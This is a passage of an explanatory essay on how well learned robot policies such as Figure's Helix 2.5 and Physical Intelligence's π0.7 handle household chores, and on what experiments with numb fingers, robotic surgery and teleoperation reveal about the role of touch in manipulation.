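One remedy is to include bad attempts and label them. Physical Intelligence adds notes on speed and quality to its training recordings, so π0.7 learns which attempts are clumsy. When the robot works, its instructions specify high quality. The labels allowed the company to use recordings of robots practising on their own, including specialised robots that had improved through reinforcement learning. π0.7 then matched the specialised robots' success at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

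### Three layers at three speeds

A model this large is too slow to keep a walking robot upright. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with three networks that run at different speeds:

| Layer | Runs | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Slowly | The scene and an instruction | A list of numbers that represents the current goal |
| System 1 | 200 times a second | That list, pictures from the head and palms, fingertip forces, joint readings | A target for every joint, from legs to fingers |
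| System 0 | 1,000 times a second | Joint readings and the body's motion | Commands to the motors |

Suppose the instruction is "Carry the bowls to the counter". System 2 identifies the bowls and outputs a goal. System 1 moves the hands around a bowl and the legs towards the counter. System 0 keeps the robot balanced as the bowl's weight shifts the robot forwards.

System 0 has only 10 million weights, so running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. It learned to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement by training on over 200,000 simulated robots in parallel. Figure says that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. This robot therefore uses matrix arithmetic for a job that conventional programs do in most robots.

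The palm cameras help when the hand blocks the head cameras' view of an object. The fingertip sensors detect a force of 3 grams, about the weight of a paperclip and roughly 1% of the force each finger needs to hold the dry cup. A sensor that detects a light press may still miss a slip, but Figure's videos show the robot picking single pills out of a box and pushing 5 millilitres from a syringe.

In one video of Helix 02, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher. It performs 61 actions in four minutes without help, closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rate and didn't say how many attempts it filmed. If each action worked 99% of the time and the robot couldn't recover from mistakes, it would finish 54% of its runs. At 95% per action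 it would finish only 4%, but a company could still get a flawless video by filming enough attempts.

Figure had also trained Helix 02 with data from the place where the robot would work, so the video didn't show what it would do in another kitchen.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure answered both questions for three chores with its next model, Helix 2.5. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from them. The numbers below come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean summary that reproduces Figure's tables.

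| Chore | What counts as success | Without human-behaviour data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys are in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels are folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet are in place, and the duvet is flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
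| **All three** | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's own text rounds the 8% up to 9%.)

The human-behaviour data is Index, a large collection of recordings of people doing things. Helix 2.5 started with random weights and learned from Index alone, whereas Helix 02 had started from a backbone trained on pictures and text. Figure then fine-tuned a separate copy for each chore on data from other places, collecting none in the 30 homes, and kept each copy's weights fixed throughout the test. The robot had therefore practised folding towels, but not with the towels or in the rooms used in the test.

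A trial failed if the robot missed a single toy, if a person had to step in for safety, or if time ran out (one minute per toy and three minutes per towel). If every toy were an independent attempt, finishing 40% of the rooms would mean that the robot dealt with about 94% of the toys. The same calculation gives 89% for towels. The robot would therefore be more useful than the 40% suggests to someone who only wants a mostly tidy room.

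The robot was slow. In one video, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A person could do it in about a minute.

The difference between 8% and 56% is far too large to be chance, and both versions had the same design, task data and test conditions. But the weaker version started from random weights, with no general training. The comparison therefore shows that starting from Index is much better than starting from random weights, but doesn't test whether recordings of people are better than the pictures, text and robot data that other companies start from.

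Figure also chose the chores, homes and toys, and counted the successes itself. The Chinese technology magazine Geek Park was impressed by the test but thought the homes looked much like 30 well-lit show flats (极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026)). None of the chores involved water, heat, glass or a child running past.

Independent tests are rare because somebody has to provide the robots and reset the room after each attempt, and they have problems too. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that in RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of policies, some teams that signed up as judges often didn't finish their evaluations. Figure's full count of failures is more informative than most of what robot companies publish.

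Two competitors criticised the result. Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, and that this robot failed almost half the time. Sunday's own robot had folded 778 of 785 garments. At that rate it would fold four in a row correctly 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure's towels, although the tests differed in other ways too. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, took the failures as proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise.

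Zhao's criticism is fair, but Ensslen's doesn't follow, because testing whether a skill generalises requires comparing unfamiliar homes with familiar ones. Figure says that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, succeeded about as often in the new homes as Helix 02 had at a site it had trained on (爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026)). If that is right, many of the failures in the 30 homes probably had little to do with unfamiliarity, and the robot may be unreliable everywhere.

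### Other chores

Towels, toys and beds are among the easier chores for robots. In February 2026, seven months before Figure's test, Rivière and Denain rated robots on six household tasks, and on furniture assembly as an industrial one:

| Task | Rating | What robots had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
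| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | All the steps, some in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | Loading a dishwasher and wiping counters, but no robot did the whole job |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in the lab | Carrying a bag, but not taking it out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in the lab | Pouring, with spills and water on the leaves |
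| Cook simple meals | Early research | Grilling meat that people had already cut, but no pasta or salad |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Holding planks in place while a person put in the screws |

Even the furniture robot's planks were special. It handled only one type, and the last one had handles made for the purpose.

Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle, rather than speed, because a robot that needs half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the work. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing a task it had trained on, in the place where it had trained, so they advise readers not to assume it could do the same elsewhere.

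The most reliable robots worked in settings that changed little. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at 60% of human speed and with 99.4% success. In three months, the company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, whose items were simple and uniform in shape. In warehouses, where companies can arrange the building around the robots, some machines already pick thousands of kinds of item, from books to bags of sweets.

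These differences make an overall success rate for housework almost meaningless. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. The failure rate would have been much lower if the list had included more napkin tasks and fewer cooking tasks.

Figure's test provides evidence of transfer, which was scarce in February, at least for humanoids that have to walk around a bed while making it. The test doesn't change the ratings for cooking or furniture, because Helix 2.5 attempted neither.

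### Keys, peanut butter and a borrowed skill

Benjie Holson, the roboticist who had pointed out that folding towels needs little force, designed a set of harder chores as a challenge to the field. These "Robot Olympics" included opening a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. Holson expected robots to need a sense of force to do them.

Physical Intelligence did many of the tasks within months, using only cameras. The company used less than nine hours of recordings for most of the tasks. "It turns out I wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only," Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The result counts against the idea that precise contact always requires touch, since a camera can see a key tilt or peanut butter smear.

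However, Rivière and Denain report that success across the tasks averaged only about 52%. The robot was also about five times slower than a person at using the key. It turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which they take as a sign that it had learned those particular locks, whereas a person can open a door with an unfamiliar key in the dark.

π0.7 provides better evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence had recorded many hours of people folding T-shirts by controlling a small two-armed robot. It then had π0.7 fold T-shirts with two UR5e arms, which are large, heavy industrial arms with imprecise grippers. The training data included other tasks on these arms but no laundry. Copying the small robot's motions wouldn't have worked, because the heavier arms have a different reach and have to approach the cloth differently.

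π0.7 succeeded about as often as the people who had recorded the original demonstrations, when they controlled the UR5e arms for the first time. They had an average of 375 hours of practice at controlling robots. For this one task, a network transferred a skill to a new body as well as experienced people did through the same machine. They would presumably have improved with a day's practice, and all of them could fold a T-shirt perfectly well by hand.

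The model did less well with an unfamiliar appliance. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence then used the person's instructions to train a second network to give such instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a human coach. When the company searched π0.7's training data for air fryers, it found two recordings of a robot closing one, and some from a public dataset.

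### The 100,000-year data gap

Two relevant recordings would be very few for a language model. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, called this difference the "100,000-year data gap". One person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model. Llama 3's 11 trillion words, for example, would take 87,000 years at 240 words a minute, without breaks.

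Teleoperation can't produce 100,000 years of recorded activity. A thousand people who each controlled a robot for 2,000 hours a year would need over 400 years to record that much.

Recording people directly is much faster because it doesn't require a robot. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second. At that rate, 2,100 times real time, it would reach 100,000 years of activity in about 48 years, or in about five if the rate rose tenfold. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which has over 100,000 homes where Figure could record.

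These recordings are a poorer match for the robot. Video of someone carrying a glass shows where the fingers were, but not how hard they pressed or what the skin felt. Human hands also differ from the robot's in size and strength. Figure's first success using only human video was in navigating cluttered rooms, where contact forces hardly matter. The improvement from 8% to 56% shows that recordings of people also help with handling objects, at least soft ones and toys.

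Figure presents the test as evidence of broad learning, partly because no test chore made up more than 1.9% of the Index data. But 1.9% of a collection this size is a lot. At the current rate, 1.9% of a single day's recording would be about 960 hours.

Goldberg proposes closing the gap with conventional engineering. If this makes robots reliable enough to sell, they can collect data while they earn money, as Waymo's cars do. DYNA's laundry robots fit this plan, although a network probably learns less from 200,000 similar towels than from 2,000 different garments.

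Reading time is also an odd unit for robot data. A reader takes in five or six tokens a second, while a single camera records millions of pixels a second. Most of those pixels repeat the previous frame, so the pixel count overstates how much new information the camera records, but the difference still makes 100,000 years a poor estimate of what robots need. A robot that does the laundry also doesn't need the law, history and computer code that take up much of a language model's training.

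### A child with one body

Children give a better estimate of how much experience housework requires. A five-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of experience, or about 1/40,000 of 100,000 years. Most five-year-olds can put 14 toys in a basket in a house they have never visited. Figure's robot did this in 40% of trials.

Part of the child's advantage comes from having just one body. A child feels everything it touches through the same skin and muscles, which change only slowly as it grows, so what it learned from handling a cup yesterday applies directly today. A robot network has to combine recordings from different robot arms, grippers and human hands, and most of these recordings contain no touch data.

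Children also learn from their own actions. A toddler who lets go of a cup sees it fall, and can do it again to check. A network trained on recordings learns only from the results of other people's actions, which are mostly successful. Reinforcement learning gives robots some experience of their own, but every failed attempt takes time and sometimes breaks something.

Evolution can't have supplied the missing 100,000 years as a list of trained weights for the brain, because the human genome is too small to hold one. The genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. The brain's synapse strengths would fill about 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Children must therefore inherit mostly instructions for how to grow and how to learn, which suggests that a better way of learning could replace a great deal of data.

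Once a network can fold towels, a company can copy it to every compatible robot in minutes, whereas each child has to learn the skill separately. A method that needs 40,000 childhoods of data could therefore still be worth paying for if it worked.

### More data or a different design?

Figure expects more training data to make its robots capable of housework in unfamiliar homes. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* says the company's robot learned new chores "just by adding new data". For Helix 2.5, Figure trained four versions on one, two, four and eight equal portions of the Index dataset. Each time the data doubled, the network got better at predicting the movements in recordings it hadn't seen. The first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power based on such results.

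We can't infer how many beds the robot will make from a smooth curve for prediction error. If each doubling of data halved the share of chores that fail, getting from 44% to 1% would take six doublings, or 64 times the data. If each doubling removed only a fifth of the failures, it would take 17 doublings, or about 130,000 times the data. Enough data would reduce failures to 1% in both cases, but nobody could collect 130,000 times as much.

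Zhang and Deng's findings on missing touch sensors and stiff arms support the other view, that the design lacks something. If a policy can't detect that a glass is slipping, or can't make the arm yield, extra recordings of towels won't help. Touch sensing also improved the handling of delicate objects, which supports this view. Holson's experience with keys counts against it, because he had expected that task to need force sensors, but more demonstrations were enough.

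The missing part could also be the ability to work out why something failed. A policy trained by imitation may repeat a movement that has just gone wrong, whereas a person stops and tries something else. Developers can put a general language model in charge of the policy to supply this ability, though a supervisor can correct a bad plan more easily than a clumsy grip. Anthropic found that current models make better use of the policy than earlier ones did, but that the pair still does slightly worse than the policy alone on manipulation overall. The strongest models do help on tasks that the policy can't do by itself.

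Geek Park's article proposes testing whether the 56% rises as Index grows or stays near half. A rise to 95% on the same robot would show that more data is enough for these three chores. If the figure stayed near half, the result would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the recordings, the network's design or the robot's hands.

A more informative experiment would vary the amount of data and the robot's design separately. Researchers could train two robots, one with touch and a compliant arm and one without, on increasing amounts of data, and count the chores each finished in homes neither had seen. If both robots kept improving and the better-equipped one only needed less data, then enough data could make up for the lack of touch and a compliant arm. If the plain robot levelled off at 70% while the other kept improving, more data could not make up for that lack. Glasses and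 eggs would be better test objects than toys because a bad grip can break them.

It would also help to know how many beds a skilled person could make by controlling Figure's robot remotely. If the person also failed in a third of the homes, engineers should improve the robot's body first.

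## People working with numb fingers or through robots

Researchers can find out whether a robot's failures come from its body or its controller by keeping a human brain in control and changing the body. They can numb a person's fingers or have the person do a task through a robot. People usually still finish the task, but they take longer and fail more often.

There are four combinations of controller and body:

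| | Human body | Robot body |
|---|---|---|
| **Human in control** | Manual work, with or without feeling in the fingers | Teleoperation and robotic surgery |
| **Machine in control** | A computer that stimulates a person's muscles | A robot running its own policy |

Having a network control a human hand would be the clearest test of matrix arithmetic, but nobody can do this properly yet. Electrodes can make a paralysed hand close around a cup, but they can't control all the muscles of the hand and forearm as finely as nerves do, or read the signals from 17,000 touch fibres. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the other three combinations.

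### Numb fingers

Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who also ran the 1984 grip experiments. In the first, a woman takes seven seconds to get a match out of a box and light it. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she takes about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box and can't pick up one that has fallen on the table. After straightening the matches in the box, she gets hold of one, then fumbles to turn it the right way round.

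Brooks takes the videos as evidence that humanoid robots will need a sense of touch. But the woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, so a good enough controller can do this without feeling in the fingertips. She could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. The videos show only one person, who may have become faster with practice.

*Feedback and feedforward processes underlying grip-load force coupling* (Gissot-Augurelle, 2003) reports how numb fingers affect grip. Ten people pinched a 250-gram object between thumb and index finger, held it still for 20 seconds, then moved it up and down once a second for another 30. Each did this 11 times with normal feeling, and nobody dropped the object. With both fingers numb, they dropped it in 36% of trials, and in another 12% it slipped before they regained their hold.

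After the injection, people lifted the object with 27% of their maximum force on average, compared with 13% before, so their initial grip wasn't too weak. But their grip then weakened faster than usual, and they didn't correct it. When they dropped the object, they typically did so about ten seconds after they began moving it.

Grip force still rose and fell with the load, with almost no delay, as it would if the brain were predicting the load rather than reacting to it. Gissot-Augurelle proposes that touch normally corrects small errors in this prediction. Without touch, the errors build up until the grip is too weak for the load.

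The anaesthetic also made the fingers more slippery, because numb skin sweats less. Talc on the fingertips didn't fully remove the difference. The coefficient of friction fell from 0.36 to 0.25, so people had to grip the object about 40% harder to hold it. At first they gripped even harder than that, but as their grip weakened, the lower friction left them less room for error.

Their maximum pinch force also fell by about a quarter. *Paradoxical effect of digital anaesthesia on force and corticospinal excitability* (Duque, Vandermeeren and colleagues, 2005) found a similar loss of 29%, although a hand muscle responded as strongly as before to magnetic stimulation of the brain. The path from brain to muscle was therefore intact, and people may have pressed less hard because they couldn't feel the result. *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* (Carteron, McPartlan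 and colleagues, 2016) found that numbing three digits of a hand also weakened the other two. Weakness doesn't explain the drops in Gissot-Augurelle's experiment, since people were gripping well below their maximum, and the weaker ones didn't drop the object significantly more often.

People with numb fingers don't drop a third of everything they hold. *The effects of digital anaesthesia on predictive grip force* (2001) reports that touch matters for gripping with no more force than needed, but much less for timing the grip. According to Gissot-Augurelle, nobody dropped the object in that experiment, probably because the trials lasted only six to ten seconds and included pauses in which people could tighten their grip.

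People partly replace the missing touch with sight. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of eleven people who moved small metal pegs between a tray and a row of holes. All of them could still do it, but they were significantly slower. In the first group of five, numbing reduced the eyes' lead over the hand from about 160 milliseconds to about 70 while people were placing pegs. People with numb fingers kept their eyes close to the hand even when it was empty, which left less time to look ahead to the next peg.

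### Moving by sight

A person with numb fingertips still has proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how hard the muscles are pulling. Ian Waterman lost both touch and proprioception from the neck down after an infection in 1971, at age 19. His muscles still worked, and he could still feel pain and temperature. At first he couldn't sit up, but he learned to move by watching his limbs and thinking through each movement, as the neurologist Jonathan Cole describes in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991).

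After well over a year of practice he could walk, and he later drove a car and held a job. Sight had replaced proprioception well enough for everyday life, but he had to concentrate on movements that other people make without thinking, and if the lights went out while he was standing, he fell.

Sight may not be able to fully replace touch when people grip objects. *How predictive is grip force control* (2003) describes a woman, G.L., who for over two decades had no sense of touch or body position from about the mouth down. The researchers compared her with three healthy people as they moved an object up and down and from side to side. They concluded that people need intact feedback to predict how hard to grip.

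This seems to conflict with the anaesthesia experiments, in which numbing the fingers didn't disrupt the timing of the grip. One explanation is that touch trains the brain's predictions, which then last for hours without touch but not for decades. G.L. had also lost proprioception, though, so the length of time without touch isn't the only difference. In *Selective deficits of grip force control* (2003), patients with reduced feeling in their fingers gripped harder than healthy people but still timed their grip well.

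*Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* reports that people with a long-term loss of feeling reach for objects more slowly and open their hands wider. They often straighten the fingers they aren't using or fold them into the palm. This may give them a clearer view of the object, or leave them fewer joints to control.

Unlike Waterman, a robot without artificial skin has sensors in its joints that measure their angles precisely, even in the dark. It is more like the woman with the match, except that she had learned to handle objects when her fingers had full feeling.

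### Surgery through a robot

Surgeons have operated through robots with little or no sense of touch for over 20 years. With the da Vinci system, which reached American hospitals in 2000, the surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified 3D picture, and moves handles that steer instruments inside the patient. Until recently the handles conveyed almost none of the force on the tissue, so surgeons had to judge it by eye, for example from how far the tissue stretched.

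Surgeons can get good results operating through a robot. Yaxley and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 326 men with prostate cancer to robotic surgery or to open surgery, in which the surgeon can feel the tissue directly. Twelve weeks later, the two groups didn't differ significantly in urinary or sexual function. But one surgeon did the robotic operations and another did the open ones, and the robot supplied magnification and steadier instruments. The trial therefore shows that direct touch wasn't essential for these results, but it doesn't rule out that touch helped.

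Experiments on force feedback isolate its effect better. In *The Role of Force Feedback in Surgery* (Wagner, Stylopoulos and Howe, 2002), people with different amounts of surgical experience used a robot to expose an artery in a synthetic model. Without force feedback, they pressed at least 50% harder on average, their peak force at least doubled, and they made over three times as many errors that would damage tissue. They weren't significantly slower or less precise.

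### Household tasks through a robot

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, compared bare hands with teleoperation on ten tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice. The robot had two arms, with two-fingered grippers for some tasks and a five-fingered hand for others. Each method got 40 attempts per task, and the times are averages for successful attempts:

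| Method | Successes in 400 attempts | Fold a towel | Pour water | Pick up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 397 (99%) | 22 s | 12 s | 19 s |
| Robot, no force feedback | 328 (82%) | 179 s | 93 s | 231 s |
| Robot, virtual-reality controls | 309 (77%) | 234 s | 104 s | 328 s |
| Robot, force feedback | 360 (90%) | 198 s | 87 s | 192 s |
| Robot, guidance from a network | 394 (98.5%) | 157 s | 78 s | 174 s |

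With force feedback, the operator's controls push back when the robot's joints meet resistance. This raised the success rate from 82% to 90% and saved time on every task except folding the towel. Some of the gain may have come from the system also carrying the weight of the controls, rather than from the operator feeling the forces.

The last method adds a network trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts. The network estimates whether the operator's current movement is likely to end in failure, and the controls steer the operator away from likely failures. With this help, operators succeeded almost as often as people using their bare hands. The robot's arms and hands were therefore good enough for these tasks, and most failures with the other methods came from limits on what the operators could perceive or command.

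Even with guidance, the ten tasks together took about six times as long as with bare hands. The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay came from slow robot arms and how much from operators being careful because they could feel so little.

Force feedback through the joints doesn't tell an operator where an object is touching the fingertip. In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) added this information to a simple robot with one finger that moved up, down, forwards and backwards. A GelSight Mini sensor on the robot's finger recorded the contact, and 32 small domes under the operator's fingertip inflated in the same pattern. Operators could feel forces through the controls in every condition, but they couldn't see the robot.

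Twelve people had to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart. With the touch display they were 46% faster, and their movements were much closer to their bare-finger movements. Without it, some pressed at different places until they found the right button. Ten other people rolled a peg forwards and back, and were 33% faster with the display. The display is crude. It has about 13 domes per square centimetre, each of which can only be up or down, while a fingertip has about 240 touch fibres in the same area.

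Another approach is to put the robot's hand close to the operator's. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a kind of glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to their own, about 10 centimetres away. The robot's fingers follow the person's, and touch sensors on them record each contact. The wearer feels forces at the finger joints but no pattern on the fingertips, so the recordings contain more detailed touch information than the wearer had when deciding how to move. Brooks first wrote that motors in the glove reproduced the contacts on the wearer's skin, but later corrected this.

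### Operators compared with policies

In *SAPS* (2026), a robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy moved a marker off a plate, closed a drawer and opened a cabinet door. The policy had learned useful movements but was unreliable with some layouts. When an operator could correct it, success averaged 93% or 98%, depending on how the operator's commands were combined with the policy's. The robot also finished significantly sooner. Its body was the same throughout, so when the operator's corrections made a task succeed, the problem had been in the policy.

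*TEAR* (2026) describes a pick-and-place robot that switches control between its policy and a human operator. It succeeded in 90% of attempts, close to the rate with an operator in control throughout and higher than with the policy alone, but it took longer than either. The policy controlled most of each attempt, so it apparently needed a person for only a small part of the movement.

Operators can also be faster. *JOIN* (2026) tested a two-armed robot for assisting people, and an expert operator finished all four tasks sooner than anyone using the more automated methods. But there were only five attempts per method and task, so small differences in success are weak evidence.

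None of these three studies compared the robot with bare hands, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test a policy working alone. Physical Intelligence's T-shirt experiment came closest to a full comparison. The operators could easily fold a shirt by hand, so the robot's body or controls limited them. π0.7 only matched the operators, and the same arms may have limited it too.

### What the comparison can get wrong

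If a human operator succeeds with a robot on a task where the policy fails, this shows that the policy is at fault only if the operator didn't see or feel anything missing from the policy's input. If both fail, the operator may have failed because of the connection to the robot rather than the robot's body.

A glass sliding out of a robot's gripper doesn't slide across the operator's skin, so it can't trigger the reflex that tightens a bare hand within about 75 milliseconds. Even the domes in Kota and colleagues' display take up to 200 milliseconds to rise most of the way. Because of these delays, an operator might drop a glass that the same robot could hold with a fast controller of its own. For the same reason, how well a person can play table tennis through a robot is a poor measure of the robot's body.

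In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, success ranged from 77% to 98.5% depending on how the operator controlled the robot. Anyone who had tried only the virtual-reality controls might have blamed the robot's hands for failures that other controls prevented. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) tested a system that accounts for contact forces and found that its benefit varied with the task and the operator's experience. With this system, novices inserting a peg pressed slightly more lightly but succeeded less often.

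An operator who can't feel a paper cup through a robot still knows from years of handling cups how easily one collapses. Operators' success at such tasks shows that the robot's cameras and motors are good enough for a controller that already has this knowledge, but not that a network could get the knowledge from camera recordings.

Kota and colleagues' experiment suggests that a person's sense of touch can help a policy indirectly. They trained two copies of π0.5 to roll the peg, one on demonstrations by operators with the touch display and one on demonstrations without it. Both copies received the same kinds of sensor readings, including pictures from the robot's fingertip. The copy trained on demonstrations with the touch display succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts and the other in 12 of 19, a difference that could be due to chance. But in successful attempts, the copy trained with the display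 was 29% faster and moved more like a person's bare finger, and those differences are too large to be due to chance.
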